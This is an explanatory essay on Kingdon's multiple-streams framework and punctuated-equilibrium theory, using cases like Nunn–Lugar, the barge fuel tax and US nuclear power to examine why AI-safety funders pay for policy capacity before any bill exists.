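# Multiple-streams and punctuated-equilibrium theories behind AI policy philanthropy

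## Why a funder would pay for policy capacity before any bill exists

The multiple-streams framework and punctuated-equilibrium theory are political science accounts of how governments come to act on some issues and not others. John Kingdon set out the multiple-streams framework in 1984. He argued that policy can change during a "policy window", a short period when a recognised problem, a ready proposal and a favourable political climate come together. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones set out punctuated-equilibrium theory in 1993 to explain why policy on many issues hardly moves for years and then changes a great deal at once. Both theories bear on when a foundation that wants better policy should spend its money, though neither was originally about artificial intelligence (AI) or charity.

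A foundation that fears a catastrophe from advanced AI may want governments to have rules in place before the danger arrives, even while no legislature is considering any. Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder of work on AI risk, entered the field in 2015, seven years before the release of ChatGPT. Two of its leaders, Berger and Oehlsen, recall in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that it concentrated on academic research, new institutions and training for people who might work on the issue. For example, it recommended $2,537,600 over two years for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) to build a research field and a supply of people to staff it. The grant seems odd at first, because nobody could say which bill those people would work on, or whether there would be one.

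Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It was first called GiveWell Labs and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). Good Ventures, which has no staff of its own, is still its main donor. Tuna and Moskovitz have given away more than $5 billion through the foundation, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. In November 2025, Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving as it set out to advise more donors (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

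### The competition for attention

In political science, an agenda is the list of subjects to which officials are paying serious attention at a given moment, and agenda setting is the process that determines which subjects get onto that list. In *Multiple streams analysis*, Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) sum up the topic in two observations. Governments take up very few of the almost unlimited number of problems they could address, and officials look at very few of the almost unlimited number of possible solutions to each problem.

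A funder would pay this early mostly because officials are short of time. They cannot study every issue, so they rely on people they trust and on whichever description of an issue prevails. For decades, tobacco could be described as a popular product that brought in jobs and tax revenue or as the cause of an epidemic, and the two descriptions call for different laws. The seriousness of a problem does not determine which description prevails, or whether anyone in government looks at the problem at all.

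*From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) describes research by Daniel Schiff on whether social media attention to AI shapes what the US Congress attends to. Schiff found that it does when people discuss the economics of AI, but not when they discuss its ethics. A funder worried about catastrophe therefore cannot assume that growing general interest in AI will bring attention to that concern. Many issues that do reach the agenda also never lead to a law.

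### Four premises, and one more

From this picture a funder can build an argument for paying early:

1. Chances for major policy change come at times that nobody can reliably predict.
2. They are short.
3. Groups that have prepared use them better than groups that have not.
4. Preparation takes years.

If all of this is true, a funder who waits for a bill before paying anyone to think about the issue will be too late, so some money should go into preparation while little is happening in the legislature, though the argument does not show how much.

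*Assessing and Opening Policy Windows*, a Commons Library guide for campaigners, notes that policy windows sometimes open predictably and lists a change of government among the things that open them. The argument for funding capacity early doesn't need windows to be unpredictable. It only requires that a group get less warning than it needs to prepare. Elections meet that condition fairly often, even though their dates are public, because a group can infer little from the date about who will win or which issues the winners will care about.

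Windows for policy change can close quickly. After a mass shooting in the United States, support for stricter gun laws can jump by as much as 20%, but public interest generally fades within a month, according to figures collected in the textbook chapter *Policy Streams and “Windows” of Opportunity*. Few bills get through Congress in that time. Proposals also take time to develop. Cairney and Zahariadis explain that a scattered community of researchers, congressional staff and interest groups has to revise a new idea until it looks workable, affordable and acceptable to elected officials, a process Kingdon called softening up. Karnofsky (2013), in *The Role of Philanthropic Funding in Politics*, quotes an essay that describes the American health care reform of 2010 as "the work of decades". According to the essay, advocacy groups and think tanks had settled the outlines well in advance, and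 foundations had paid for years of meetings with the small-business groups that could have blocked it.

Thomas Birkland's work, which Signé summarises, offers general support for the claim that preparation helps. Birkland studied focusing events, which are sudden events, such as disasters, that draw attention to a problem. He found that whether such an event opens a policy window depends partly on whether organised groups already exist to make use of it.

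Open Philanthropy has cited the Nunn–Lugar Act of 1991 as an example. Under the act, the United States paid to secure and dismantle Soviet nuclear weapons. Two American foundations, the Carnegie Corporation and the MacArthur Foundation, had funded arms control research since the 1980s, including a $5 million MacArthur grant to the Brookings Institution in 1989. In the autumn of 1991, as the Soviet Union collapsed, Senator Sam Nunn and Representative Les Aspin proposed aid for securing the weapons but had to withdraw the plan. On 19 November, Carnegie's president brought Ashton Carter, whose Harvard team had just finished a foundation-funded study of the Soviet arsenal, to meet Nunn and Senator Richard Lugar. Two days later Carter briefed a larger group of senators. Several who had opposed the earlier plan changed their minds, and Congress passed a similar one within weeks.

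It is unclear how much of this the foundations caused. Carnegie Corporation of New York (2012) states that the report led to the act, but Carnegie paid for the report. The historian Benjamin Soskis (2013) gives a more careful account in *Nunn-Lugar Report*. Nunn and Lugar were working on a similar scheme before they heard Carter, and Soviet visitors to Washington did much to convey the urgency. Soskis thinks a bill of this kind might have passed anyway, though almost certainly more slowly, and delay was dangerous in late 1991. This is also a single case that people remember because it worked, and I doubt that task forces whose reports nobody read are as well documented.

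The claim that there will be only one chance is a separate premise, which the other four do not imply. Suppose windows for some kind of law open at random, once every eight years on average, and stay open for six months. Prepared groups succeed half the time and unprepared groups one time in ten, and a competent group takes five years to build. All four premises hold in this example, yet forty years would offer about five windows. Kingdon also expected windows to recur. *Policy Streams and “Windows” of Opportunity* quotes him as saying that people who miss one "must bide their time until the next opportunity comes along". A passage in Hudson, in *Policy Windows*, recounts his comparison with a space launch, in which a crew that misses its launch window waits for the next alignment.

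Belief in a near deadline can justify expecting at most one window. Suppose policy can affect how advanced AI turns out only during the next four years. At the same rate of one window every eight years, the chance of two or more windows in that time is about 9%. But this expectation rests on a forecast about AI, not on Kingdon's theory. The same forecast puts the chance of exactly one window at about 30% and the chance of none at about 61%. A group that takes five years to build would not be ready for any window in that period.

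### What the money buys

Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell who later ran Open Philanthropy, listed the common ways to use money to influence policy. A funder can pay for lobbying, which often means giving expertise to legislators who already agree. It can pay for think tanks, academic research, grassroots organising, lawsuits and efforts to shape media coverage. It can support long-lived networks such as the Federalist Society, which brings together conservative lawyers and is tied to no single bill. It can also spend on elections, within legal limits. Karnofsky suspected that money affects policy most when the route is long and indirect.

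Capacity building is the part of this list that keeps its value when the bill changes, because it produces trained people, organisations, networks and research that can serve policies nobody has chosen yet. A campaign for a particular bill loses most of its value if the bill fails, but an analyst who knows how to test AI systems can work on the next bill, in a think tank or a ministry.

In AI, funders pay for fairly ordinary things. Open Philanthropy's call for proposals on AI governance covers research projects, training and mentorship programmes, and general support for existing organisations. First grants are typically $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years, according to a summary posted under *Announcing Open Philanthropy's AI governance and policy RFP*. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) says that BlueDot Impact, which runs online courses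 on AI safety, has trained more than 4,500 people. It also says that MATS, a research programme that pairs newcomers with mentors, reports that 80% of its alumni go on to work in the field. These figures don't show whether any law came out better, which is the usual difficulty with paying for capacity that may go unused for years.

Open Philanthropy said it funded policy capacity mainly because it was unsure which policies to support. In *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far*, Muehlhauser explained that its staff often could not tell whether achieving a given policy goal would do good or harm, which he called sign uncertainty. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe, for example, might reduce the danger, or it might give the lead to states with lower safety standards. A funder in that position has reason to pay for research that might settle the question and for people who can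 act on the answer. That reason would hold even if the funder could predict when policy windows would open, so not every early grant should be read as a bet on Kingdon's theory.

### Four things called a window

People who discuss AI policy use the word "window" for at least four different things, which causes much of the confusion over early spending.

Kingdon's policy window is an opening in government, which DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity* as an often fleeting opportunity to join a problem, a proposal and a political moment. The period after ChatGPT's release is a plausible AI example. Berger and Oehlsen write that governments began to prioritize AI competitiveness and access to semiconductors. A think tank with a finished proposal on chips had officials to take it to, though the same officials may have been less interested in a proposal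 on catastrophic accidents.

The Overton window is the range of ideas that a politician can support without seeming extreme. The idea that AI might cause a catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war has moved towards this range, partly because the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all said that preventing such an outcome should be a global priority.

A funding window is a period in which an extra grant is expected to do more good than usual. In October 2025, Coefficient Giving described a "narrow window of opportunity for philanthropic funding" in AI safety. It gave four reasons, all about donors: Good Ventures declines some promising grants, policy groups need money from more than one source, a dominant funder has blind spots, and the field has too little money overall. It estimated that outside donors could find grants two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures'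 marginal ones.

There is also a deadline after which policy can no longer change how advanced AI turns out. Less than seven weeks after the October post, Coefficient Giving used almost the same phrase for this deadline, warning that AI's risks leave "a narrow window to implement technical and policy safeguards". A donor who read both announcements could easily think they made the same claim.

An argument that switches between these meanings of "window" can look sound when it is not. For example, someone might argue that policy windows close quickly, that nobody can change the outcome once the window on AI closes, and that a funder should therefore put most of its budget into the bills now before the legislature. The first premise is true of Kingdon's windows, which recur. The second is true of the deadline, which may be years away and may come after several policy windows or none. The conclusion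 does not follow, because no single meaning of "window" makes both premises true.

An idea can be widely accepted, and so inside the Overton window, without a policy window opening for it. Universal background checks for gun buyers have drawn more than 90% support in American polls, yet Congress has still not enacted them. An open funding window does not mean that legislators are ready to act either. A fellowship programme may be short of money in a year when no committee has scheduled a hearing on AI. If preparation takes years, a grant to the programme is worth most in that year.

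## 1972–1984: Kingdon's three streams and the policy window

Kingdon's framework grew out of a theory about how universities make decisions. In *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice*, Cohen, March and Olsen (1972) studied "organized anarchies", organisations whose members have inconsistent goals, do not fully understand how their own procedures work, and come and go. Universities were their main example, though they thought the description fitted almost any organisation part of the time.

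### The garbage can

Cohen and colleagues proposed that problems, solutions, participants and occasions for a decision arrive more or less independently of one another. They thought decisions often didn't follow the usual picture, in which people notice a problem, look for solutions, compare them and choose one. An occasion might be a contract to sign or a post to fill, and people dump into it whatever problems and solutions they happen to have, as if into a garbage can. A solution may come before anyone has a problem for it, as when a computer firm with a product to sell looks for a payroll office that could use it.

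They then built a simple computer simulation with ten decisions, twenty problems, ten decision makers and twenty time periods. The decision makers together supply 5.5 units of energy per period, but only 60% of it is useful because solutions are imperfect. That leaves 20 × 5.5 × 0.6 = 66 useful units over the whole run. Each problem takes 1.1, 2.2 or 3.3 units to solve, depending on the load the researchers set. Solving all twenty therefore takes 22, 44 or 66 units, so there is just enough energy even under the heaviest load.

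Energy and problems move towards the available decision closest to completion. The organisation makes a decision once the energy spent on it is enough for all the problems attached to it, which can happen in three ways. It can solve the problems (resolution), decide before any problems become attached (oversight), or decide after the problems have moved to another decision (flight). Suppose a faculty cannot agree on a new curriculum because members keep using the debate to fight over staffing. When a reorganisation comes up, the staffing fight moves there, and the faculty passes the curriculum easily, with the staffing dispute still unresolved.

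Cohen and colleagues ran 324 versions of their simulation. On average, the organisation made nine of its ten decisions but left 12.3 of the twenty problems unsolved. About 40% of decisions solved a problem. Even under the lightest load, when the organisation had three times the energy it needed, only 55% did. In versions that ranked problems by importance, the organisation solved 48% of the less important problems that arrived early and 25% of those that arrived late. For important problems, arrival time made almost no difference.

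These figures follow from the rules of the simulation and do not measure any real university. The simulation also never tested the most famous part of the theory, the idea of solutions in search of problems, which Kingdon borrowed. It contains no separate solutions that could be matched to different problems, only the 60% discount.

### What Kingdon changed

Kingdon, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, thought the US federal government looked a good deal like an organised anarchy. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he kept the problem stream, turned solutions into a policy stream, and added a politics stream that included elections and public mood. He dropped the separate stream for participants, because the same senator or lobbyist can be active in all three. Occasions for a decision became policy windows. He also saw more order than the term "garbage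 can" suggests, and much of the book describes what makes a problem or proposal last.

Kingdon distinguished the governmental agenda, which is the agenda as a whole, from the decision agenda, the smaller set of subjects within it on which officials are about to act. A new problem or a change in politics alone can put a subject on the governmental agenda. A subject generally needs a problem, a workable proposal and political support together to reach the decision agenda, and tends not to stay there long if one is missing.

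This put him at odds with the common view at the time that policy changes by small steps. He accepted that specialists often develop proposals gradually, but found that subjects could become prominent quite suddenly. Baumgartner and Jones later centred their own theory on such jumps.

### The interviews and case studies

According to SuperSummary's study guide to *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, Kingdon drew on 247 interviews from 1976 to 1979, 133 about health and 114 about transport. He asked congressional staff, civil servants, political appointees, lobbyists, journalists and researchers which subjects were occupying people in their field. Because he repeated the interviews each year, he could track how attention to each subject changed without relying on what people remembered years later. The period included the change of president from Gerald Ford to Jimmy Carter in January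 1977.

Kingdon added 23 case studies, which covered failed proposals as well as successful ones, whereas the Nunn–Lugar example is a single success.

Interest groups came up as important in 84% of the interviews; academics, researchers and consultants in 66%; and the mass media in only 26%. Kingdon concluded that prominent people, such as the president and leading members of Congress, mostly determine which subjects get attention, while less visible specialists mostly determine which proposals officials consider. If so, a foundation that pays for research should expect more influence over the content of a policy than over whether the subject gets attention.

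The percentages measure what insiders believed, which may differ from actual influence. Someone who works on health policy learns little from a newspaper story about it, but the story may still affect voters, and through them Congress. The evidence also comes from one country in the 1970s, and from two fields in which the federal government already had large programmes and experienced staff, so it is less informative about a new subject that no department is yet responsible for.

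### Problems, policies and politics

For Kingdon, a bad condition becomes a problem only when people come to believe that something should be done about it. How they classify the problem can strongly affect which solution they favor. If officials treat disabled people's difficulty getting around as a transport problem, a van service may look like a good answer. Treating it as a civil rights problem implies that disabled people should be able to use the same buses and trains as everyone else, which may cost far more.

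Officials learn about problems partly from indicators, such as the number of road deaths or the cost of Medicare, the federal health programme for older people. They take a large change in one of these numbers as a sign that something has gone wrong. They also get feedback on existing programmes through audits, complaints and cost overruns. Sometimes a focusing event forces them to pay attention to a problem, as when the Penn Central railroad's bankruptcy in 1970 threatened freight service across the Northeast.

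Kingdon thought a disaster was usually not enough by itself to put a problem on the policy agenda. It has more effect if it confirms a worry people already had, or if similar events follow. It can also act as an early warning that leads officials to check the indicators, but if those look normal, interest may soon pass. Attention can fade even when the condition stays as bad, because people get used to it or discover what a remedy would cost.

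The policy stream consists of proposals that circulate among specialists in government, universities, think tanks and interest groups. Kingdon compared it to the "primeval soup" in which life began, because ideas float around, collide and combine, and most disappear. The survivors tend to be technically feasible and to fit the specialists' values. They also have to look likely to survive later constraints, including the budget, public opinion and the views of elected politicians. Specialists drop some ideas because they expect politicians to reject them, so the streams are not fully independent.

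Softening up, the slow process of revising an idea and getting people used to it, happens largely in this stream. Advocates publish papers, give speeches and testify at hearings. A member of Congress may introduce a bill that has no chance of passing, just so colleagues will have heard of the idea when it comes up again. Kingdon thought that without this work, even a good proposal at the right moment would probably fail.

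Kingdon's politics stream included the national mood, elections, the balance among interest groups, and changes of personnel within government. The national mood is what officials think the public will tolerate, which they judge from letters, meetings, the press and polls. Kingdon thought mood and elections together did more than interest groups to set the agenda. Interest groups had more success blocking proposals or changing their details.

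Specialists mostly seek agreement by persuading one another with evidence and argument, whereas politicians bargain and may support a bill because it now includes something for their district. A think tank with an excellent report may therefore be able to persuade specialists but have nothing to offer a hostile committee chair.

### How windows open and close

A change in either the problem stream or the politics stream can open a policy window. In a problem window, officials decide that a condition needs attention and look for a proposal that might help. In a political window, an event such as an election brings in people who want to act on a theme they already favour, and they look for proposals that fit the theme and problems that would justify those proposals. Advocates may therefore need to describe the same proposal differently, for example as a remedy after an accident but as part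 of the president's programme when addressing a new administration.

Some policy windows open on schedule. Congress works through a budget every year, and many federal programmes expire on a fixed date unless it renews them, so advocates know well in advance when it will have to discuss them and can plan their spending around the date. Other windows open without warning, after an accident or the sudden departure of an important official. Preparing for these costs more because a group has to be ready more or less all the time.

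Advocates can't always tell whether a window is open. Carter had promised national health insurance in his 1976 campaign, and the Democrats controlled both houses of Congress, so advocates had good reason to think their chance had come. But the administration, worried about inflation and the budget, put control of hospital costs first. In 1979 it proposed a limited insurance plan while Senator Edward Kennedy promoted a broader one, and Congress passed neither. Kingdon treated windows as partly a matter of perception, because people act on their own estimate of what is possible and can be wrong.

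He gave five reasons why windows close:

1. Officials believe they have dealt with the problem, usually because they have passed a law or made some other decision.
2. Advocates fail to get action and are unwilling to spend more time or political capital on trying.
3. The event that opened the window passes out of the news.
4. The people whose arrival opened the window leave office.
5. Nobody has a workable proposal ready.

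Of the reasons Kingdon gives for a policy window closing, a funder that pays for preparation can do most about the lack of a ready proposal. It may also help keep advocates from giving up after a setback by paying them to continue. It can do very little to keep an accident in the news or a sympathetic minister in office. A weak law may be worse for advocates than no law if it convinces officials that they have finished with the subject.

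Kingdon wrote that policy windows open infrequently and stay open only briefly, but he gave no typical length, and his interviews were not designed to measure one. He expected more windows to come, though he warned that the wait could be long. Cairney and Zahariadis, summarising his argument, say that most windows for major change close before anyone can exploit them. That is plausible but hard to quantify, because a researcher would have to count all the windows that led to nothing, and these leave few traces.

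### Coupling and policy entrepreneurs

Policy entrepreneurs, people willing to put time, reputation or money into a proposal, are mainly responsible for joining the streams, or coupling them. Power to Persuade's *Tips for policy success* quotes Kingdon as saying they "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand". They wait for a problem or political change that suits what they already want. Kingdon thought they needed persistence above all, along with political connections, negotiating skill and some claim to be heard, such as expertise or high office.

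Kingdon's best-known illustration is urban mass transit. Its supporters first promoted buses and trains as an answer to traffic congestion, then as a way to clean the air when pollution became a major concern, and then as a way to save energy after the oil shortages of the 1970s. The solution stayed roughly the same while the problem changed, which is broadly consistent with the garbage can model.

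Kingdon judged entrepreneurs very or somewhat important in 15 of his 23 case studies and unimportant in only three. This is decent evidence that they were usually present, but weaker evidence that they affected the outcome. Nearly every law that passes has somebody who worked hard for it, and the book does not compare similar policy windows with and without a skilled entrepreneur.

### A case: charging barges for the waterways

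One of Kingdon's cases is the charge that barge operators pay to use American rivers. For most of the twentieth century operators paid nothing, although the federal government built and maintained the channels and locks. Presidents since Franklin Roosevelt proposed a charge, but Congress repeatedly refused.

The problem stream included a familiar complaint that taxpayers were subsidising barges that competed with railways. A more urgent problem appeared on the Mississippi at Alton, Illinois, where Lock and Dam 26 was in poor condition and delayed traffic. The government planned to replace it, but railways and environmental groups sued, and in 1974 a federal court stopped the project because Congress had not authorised it.

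By 1977, the policy stream already contained a solution, a tax on barge fuel. Economists and transport officials had discussed user charges for decades, and the fuel tax was easy to understand and collect.

In the politics stream, the lawsuit meant that the barge operators, who had blocked a charge for years, now needed Congress to approve the new lock. Pete Domenici, a Republican senator from New Mexico, which had no barge industry to oppose him, proposed tying approval of the lock to a charge. Carter, who was sceptical of expensive water projects, supported a charge and threatened to veto a bill for the lock without one.

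Domenici was the policy entrepreneur who coupled the streams. After long bargaining, Congress passed a law in October 1978 that authorised the lock and introduced a fuel tax of 4 cents a gallon from 1980, rising to 10 cents by 1985. The tax covered only a small part of the waterways' cost because a higher tax would have lost too many votes.

The case fits the framework well, but it shows how hard a window can be to classify. The lock belonged to the problem stream and the new president to the political stream, but the court order that gave Domenici his leverage does not fit neatly into either. Probably no one preparing a waterway charge in 1970 could have predicted that a lawsuit by railways would create the opportunity.

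### Spillover

Kingdon used the term "spillover" for the way success in one area can make it easier to act in a similar one. Politicians who have gained from one reform look for another like it. The winning coalition can sometimes stay together for the next fight, and advocates can argue from precedent. Even a modest law may matter if it establishes a principle. Once barge operators were paying a fuel tax, the argument was mostly about the rate, and in 1986 Congress voted to raise it in steps to 20 cents a gallon.

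Kingdon's main example was deregulation. Congress removed most controls on airline fares and routes in 1978, and in 1980 it loosened the rules for trucking and railways. Supporters could point to the airlines as evidence that deregulation was practical and popular.

The later laws might have passed even without the first, because inflation was high throughout the period and economists had criticised the regulation of all three industries for years. But if spillover is real, the value of a first law depends partly on the later changes it makes possible, so both sides have reason to fight harder over it than its immediate effects would justify.

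### Attention, laws and results

Kingdon set out to explain why officials take up some subjects and proposals and neglect others. His theory is strongest on timing. It helps explain why Congress passed a waterway charge in 1978 after rejecting the same idea for decades. It explains less about why some ideas never receive serious attention, which may depend on more permanent things such as the constitution, the structure of the economy or who holds power.

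Kingdon's account does not explain which bills pass. National health insurance was prominent under Carter but did not become law. Signé treats adoption as a separate step, in which a government formally selects one of the competing ideas. Predicting that step would require knowing much more about committees, votes and vetoes than the three streams cover. DeLeo and colleagues note that the framework began as a theory of agenda setting and that researchers later extended it to decisions, implementation and the ending of policies.

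Another of Kingdon's cases, the health maintenance organisation (HMO), shows how much can happen after a policy window has been used. An HMO provides medical care for a fixed payment in advance, so its doctors do not earn more by giving more treatment. In 1970 the Nixon administration wanted to control the cost of public health programmes. Paul Ellwood, a Minneapolis physician, persuaded officials to promote prepaid care, which had existed for decades, under the new name. Congress passed a law to support HMOs in 1973, but HMOs that wanted federal help had to offer such generous benefits, on such strict terms, that many could not compete with ordinary insurers. Few grew quickly until Congress relaxed the rules in 1976. A funder who had paid for Ellwood's work and stopped when the law passed would have missed the three years in which people learned that the law did not work well.

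## 1993–2009: Punctuated-equilibrium theory

Kingdon's interviews covered four years, long enough to watch subjects come and go but too short to see an industry gain control of a policy and lose it again. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, then both at Texas A&M University, wanted to follow policies for decades. In *The Politics of Disequilibrium* (1991), their proposal for the book that became *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), they planned to trace eight issues through the twentieth century, including nuclear power, pesticides, smoking and child abuse. They tracked press coverage, congressional hearings and interest groups, and compared these with figures on the underlying problem to see whether attention rose because the problem had got worse. They found that this was usually not the reason.

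Baumgartner and Jones took the term "punctuated equilibrium" from evolutionary biology. Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould had used it in 1972 for the idea that species stay much the same for long periods and then change quickly. Baumgartner and Jones thought most policies behave similarly, and that the arrangements that keep a policy stable also help explain why it changes abruptly when those arrangements fail.

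### Monopolies, images and venues

A policy monopoly is a settled group of officials and interests that controls an issue, supported by a widely accepted description of it, which Baumgartner and Jones called the policy image. The image usually combines some facts with an emotional judgement, such as "progress" or "danger". A venue is any institution with the authority to decide on the issue, such as a congressional committee, government agency, state or court.

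Cairney (2011), in *Punctuated Equilibrium*, describes how the members of a monopoly keep other people out. They may present the problem as solved except for the details, or as too dull or technical for anyone else. They also settle their disagreements privately, because outsiders who are asked for support once will want a say next time. This does not require a conspiracy, since leaders who are short of time leave most decisions to specialists, who rely on the organisations that know the subject.

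People who lose under a monopoly can try to change its members' minds or look for a more sympathetic venue. Baumgartner and Jones called the second strategy venue shopping. In the 1960s, for example, environmental groups that kept losing regulatory decisions in the federal bureaucracy appealed to members of Congress who had not previously been involved. Congress passed the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, which gave the groups better access to the courts. Cairney notes that advocates often find a good venue by trial and error.

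### The rise and fall of nuclear power

The theory's main example was civilian nuclear power in the United States. In 1946 Congress put atomic energy under a new agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), and a single congressional committee, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. From 1954 private companies could own reactors, and the AEC both promoted the industry and regulated its safety. Nuclear power had a very favourable policy image, as supporters expected it to bring jobs, cleaner air and electricity "too cheap to meter". Once the government had committed itself, most people stopped paying attention and left the details to the utilities, the engineers, the AEC and the Joint Committee, nearly all of whom wanted more reactors.

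Baumgartner and Jones measured the image by judging whether articles on nuclear power listed in *The Readers' Guide to Periodical Literature*, an index of American magazines, were good or bad news for the industry. They also used published records of congressional hearings to see which committees took an interest and whether they were friendly or critical.

Most early articles were favourable. In the late 1960s environmentalists, people who lived near proposed plants and some nuclear scientists began to question the industry's safety, often at the public hearings held before a reactor was licensed. By the 1970s coverage had grown and critical articles had begun to outnumber favourable ones. More congressional committees held hearings, which became more hostile.

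The industry's opponents also gained new venues. In 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the AEC was not properly applying the National Environmental Policy Act to a plant at Calvert Cliffs, Maryland. Congress abolished the AEC in 1974 and gave its safety work to a separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission. California restricted new plants in 1976, and the following year Congress dissolved the Joint Committee and divided its responsibilities among several other committees.

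The decline was well under way before the accident at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in March 1979. American utilities had placed their last reactor orders of the century in 1978, and they eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered since 1974. Like Kingdon, Baumgartner and Jones thought disasters often dramatise an existing worry, and Three Mile Island fits this fairly well.

The timing is strong evidence that no single accident stopped the industry's growth, but weaker evidence that the new image did. After the oil shock of 1973, demand for electricity grew much more slowly, borrowing became expensive, and utilities cancelled coal plants as well. Critics probably made reactors more expensive by winning stricter rules and longer reviews, but counts of articles and hearings can't show how much of the extra cost critics caused.

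### How a small loss of control grows

Attempts to change a policy usually meet negative feedback, which pushes the policy back towards where it was. When environmentalists organise, for instance, so does the industry they criticise, and the policy hardly moves. With positive feedback, each change makes another more likely. A new image interests people who had ignored the issue, and some of them work in other venues. When they hold their own hearings, the resulting news brings in more people. Politicians also watch one another. A senator has little reason to study a bill that seems to have no chance, but may study it once colleagues support it.

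In a hypothetical legislature, ten committee chairs are numbered from zero to nine, and each will hold a hearing once at least that many colleagues have done so. Chair 0 acts alone, which is enough for chair 1, and so on until all ten have held hearings. If chair 1 instead waits for two colleagues, only chair 0 holds a hearing, although nine of the ten chairs are as willing as before. The sociologist Mark Granovetter used a similar example in 1978 to explain why one crowd riots and another, almost identical, does not.

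For a funder, this means that persuading one more committee would usually matter very little but could occasionally matter a great deal. But someone who interviewed all ten chairs might not notice the difference between the two cases.

### Limited attention and friction

In *The Politics of Attention* (2005), Jones and Baumgartner offered a more general account that applies even where no policy monopoly exists. Officials have limited attention, so they overlook many changes in the world. Even when they agree that a problem is serious, they face friction, meaning the rules and demands on time and resources that keep institutions from responding to new information until pressure builds. In the United States, for example, a bill generally needs a majority in both houses of Congress and the president's signature, and its supporters have to take time away from other work.

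The authors thought governments therefore tend to respond too little at first and then too much. *Theoretical perspectives on policy dynamics*, a chapter in a study of Swedish counter-terrorism policy, quotes their view that officials underrate new threats "until and unless some significant threshold of urgency is crossed". Their extreme example was the attacks of 11 September 2001.

Suppose new evidence justifies raising a safety agency's budget by one unit each year for ten years. Conditions then improve, and the evidence justifies cutting it by one unit each year for the next ten. Legislators who responded immediately would make ten one-unit increases and then ten one-unit cuts. But suppose budget fights are so difficult that legislators act only when the budget is 10 units away from what the evidence supports. They do nothing for nine years and raise the budget by 10 units in the tenth.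 They then do nothing for nine more years and cut it by 10 units in the twentieth.

In this example, the budget increased in year ten because that year's evidence took the total past the threshold. The new evidence was no stronger than the evidence in year three. Anyone who saw only the budget would probably look for an event that caused the increase, but there was none.

### Kurtosis

Researchers usually measure this pattern with kurtosis, which indicates how much of the variation in a set of numbers comes from extreme values. It is the fourth central moment divided by the square of the variance:

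kurtosis = [average of (x − mean)⁴] ÷ [average of (x − mean)²]²

A normal curve has a kurtosis of 3. This is a natural benchmark because the combined changes would tend to follow a roughly normal curve if officials responded in proportion to many independent pieces of information. A higher kurtosis usually means many tiny changes and a few very large ones.

The budget with friction has 20 yearly changes, of which 18 are zero, one is +10 and one is −10. Their mean is 0, so the variance is the average squared change, 200 ÷ 20 = 10, and the fourth central moment is the average fourth power, 20,000 ÷ 20 = 1,000. The kurtosis is therefore 1,000 ÷ 10² = 10. The legislators who responded every year received the same evidence, but the variance and fourth central moment of their budget changes are both 1, so the kurtosis is 1.

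The budget with friction had two changes of 10 or more, in either direction, in twenty years. If changes followed a normal curve with the same variance of 10, changes that large would happen about once in 640 years.

Kurtosis is very sensitive to single observations. Without the cut in year twenty, it would have been about 18 instead of 10. Researchers therefore pool yearly changes across many spending categories, and some use L-kurtosis, a related measure that is less sensitive to extreme values.

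High kurtosis doesn't prove that friction is responsible, because the world might produce a few huge problems among many small ones, and even a government that responded perfectly would then make a few huge changes. Jones and Baumgartner's best answer was to compare American institutions. They found lower kurtosis in election results and news coverage than in government budgets, which have to pass through more stages before anything changes. Large events affect all three, so they alone wouldn't explain the difference. The comparison is reasonable evidence for friction, although election results and budgets differ in many other ways too.

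### Budgets in Europe and North America

*A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets* (Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2009) tested the idea on budgets from several Western democracies. Most yearly changes were small, but very large ones were much more common than a normal curve would predict. This held for presidential and parliamentary systems and for different levels of government. In most places, increases were more punctuated than cuts. Local budgets were less punctuated than national ones, and the differences between countries roughly matched how much friction their institutions were likely to create.

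The "law" in the title is that the changes follow a power function, so their frequency falls by a constant factor each time their size doubles. For example, if changes above 10% are four times as common as changes above 20%, then changes above 20% are four times as common as changes above 40%. Large changes become rare much faster under a normal curve, where values more than four standard deviations from the mean are about 700 times rarer than values more than two standard deviations from it.

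Two members of the team later warned that political scientists had often tested for power functions too loosely (Fatke, Breunig and Jones 2020). *How to Assess Power Law Behavior Using Stochastic Process Methods* criticised the usual method, which is to plot the data on logarithmic scales and look for a straight line. Other distributions with many extreme values can also look almost straight over a limited range. This weakens the claim that budgets follow a power function, but not the more basic finding about small and very large changes.

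Budget data also cover only policies that cost governments money. They would miss a law requiring companies to test their AI systems if it added almost nothing to public spending, though such a law could matter a great deal.

Even a stable budget can change a lot over time. If officials add a fixed percentage to last year's figure, spending grows exponentially, and at 5% a year it doubles in about 14 years. In *An Integrated Theory of Budgetary Politics and Some Empirical Tests*, Jones, Zalányi and Érdi (2014) studied US government spending from 1791 to 2010 and found three periods that fit this model closely, separated by upheavals associated with wars or economic collapse.

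Disasters often don't lead governments to change policy. In *Dynamics of policy change*, Plümer and Schiffers (2022) cite a worldwide study by Daniel Nohrstedt and colleagues, who found no relationship between disasters and policy change. They also point out that small changes can add up to a major one, which researchers may miss if they look only for sudden jumps.

### What lobbyists got for their money

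Budgets show how often governments change course, but not what advocates achieve by spending more. Baumgartner, who spoke with GiveWell about his research in 2013, had studied that question with four other political scientists in *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009). To avoid the famous fights that most people study, they drew organisations at random from federal lobbying reports, giving more active organisations a higher chance of selection. They then asked a lobbyist at each one to name the last federal issue they had worked on.

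The study covered 98 issues, from trade with China to payment rates for social workers in nursing homes. The researchers interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002 and followed each issue for about four years.

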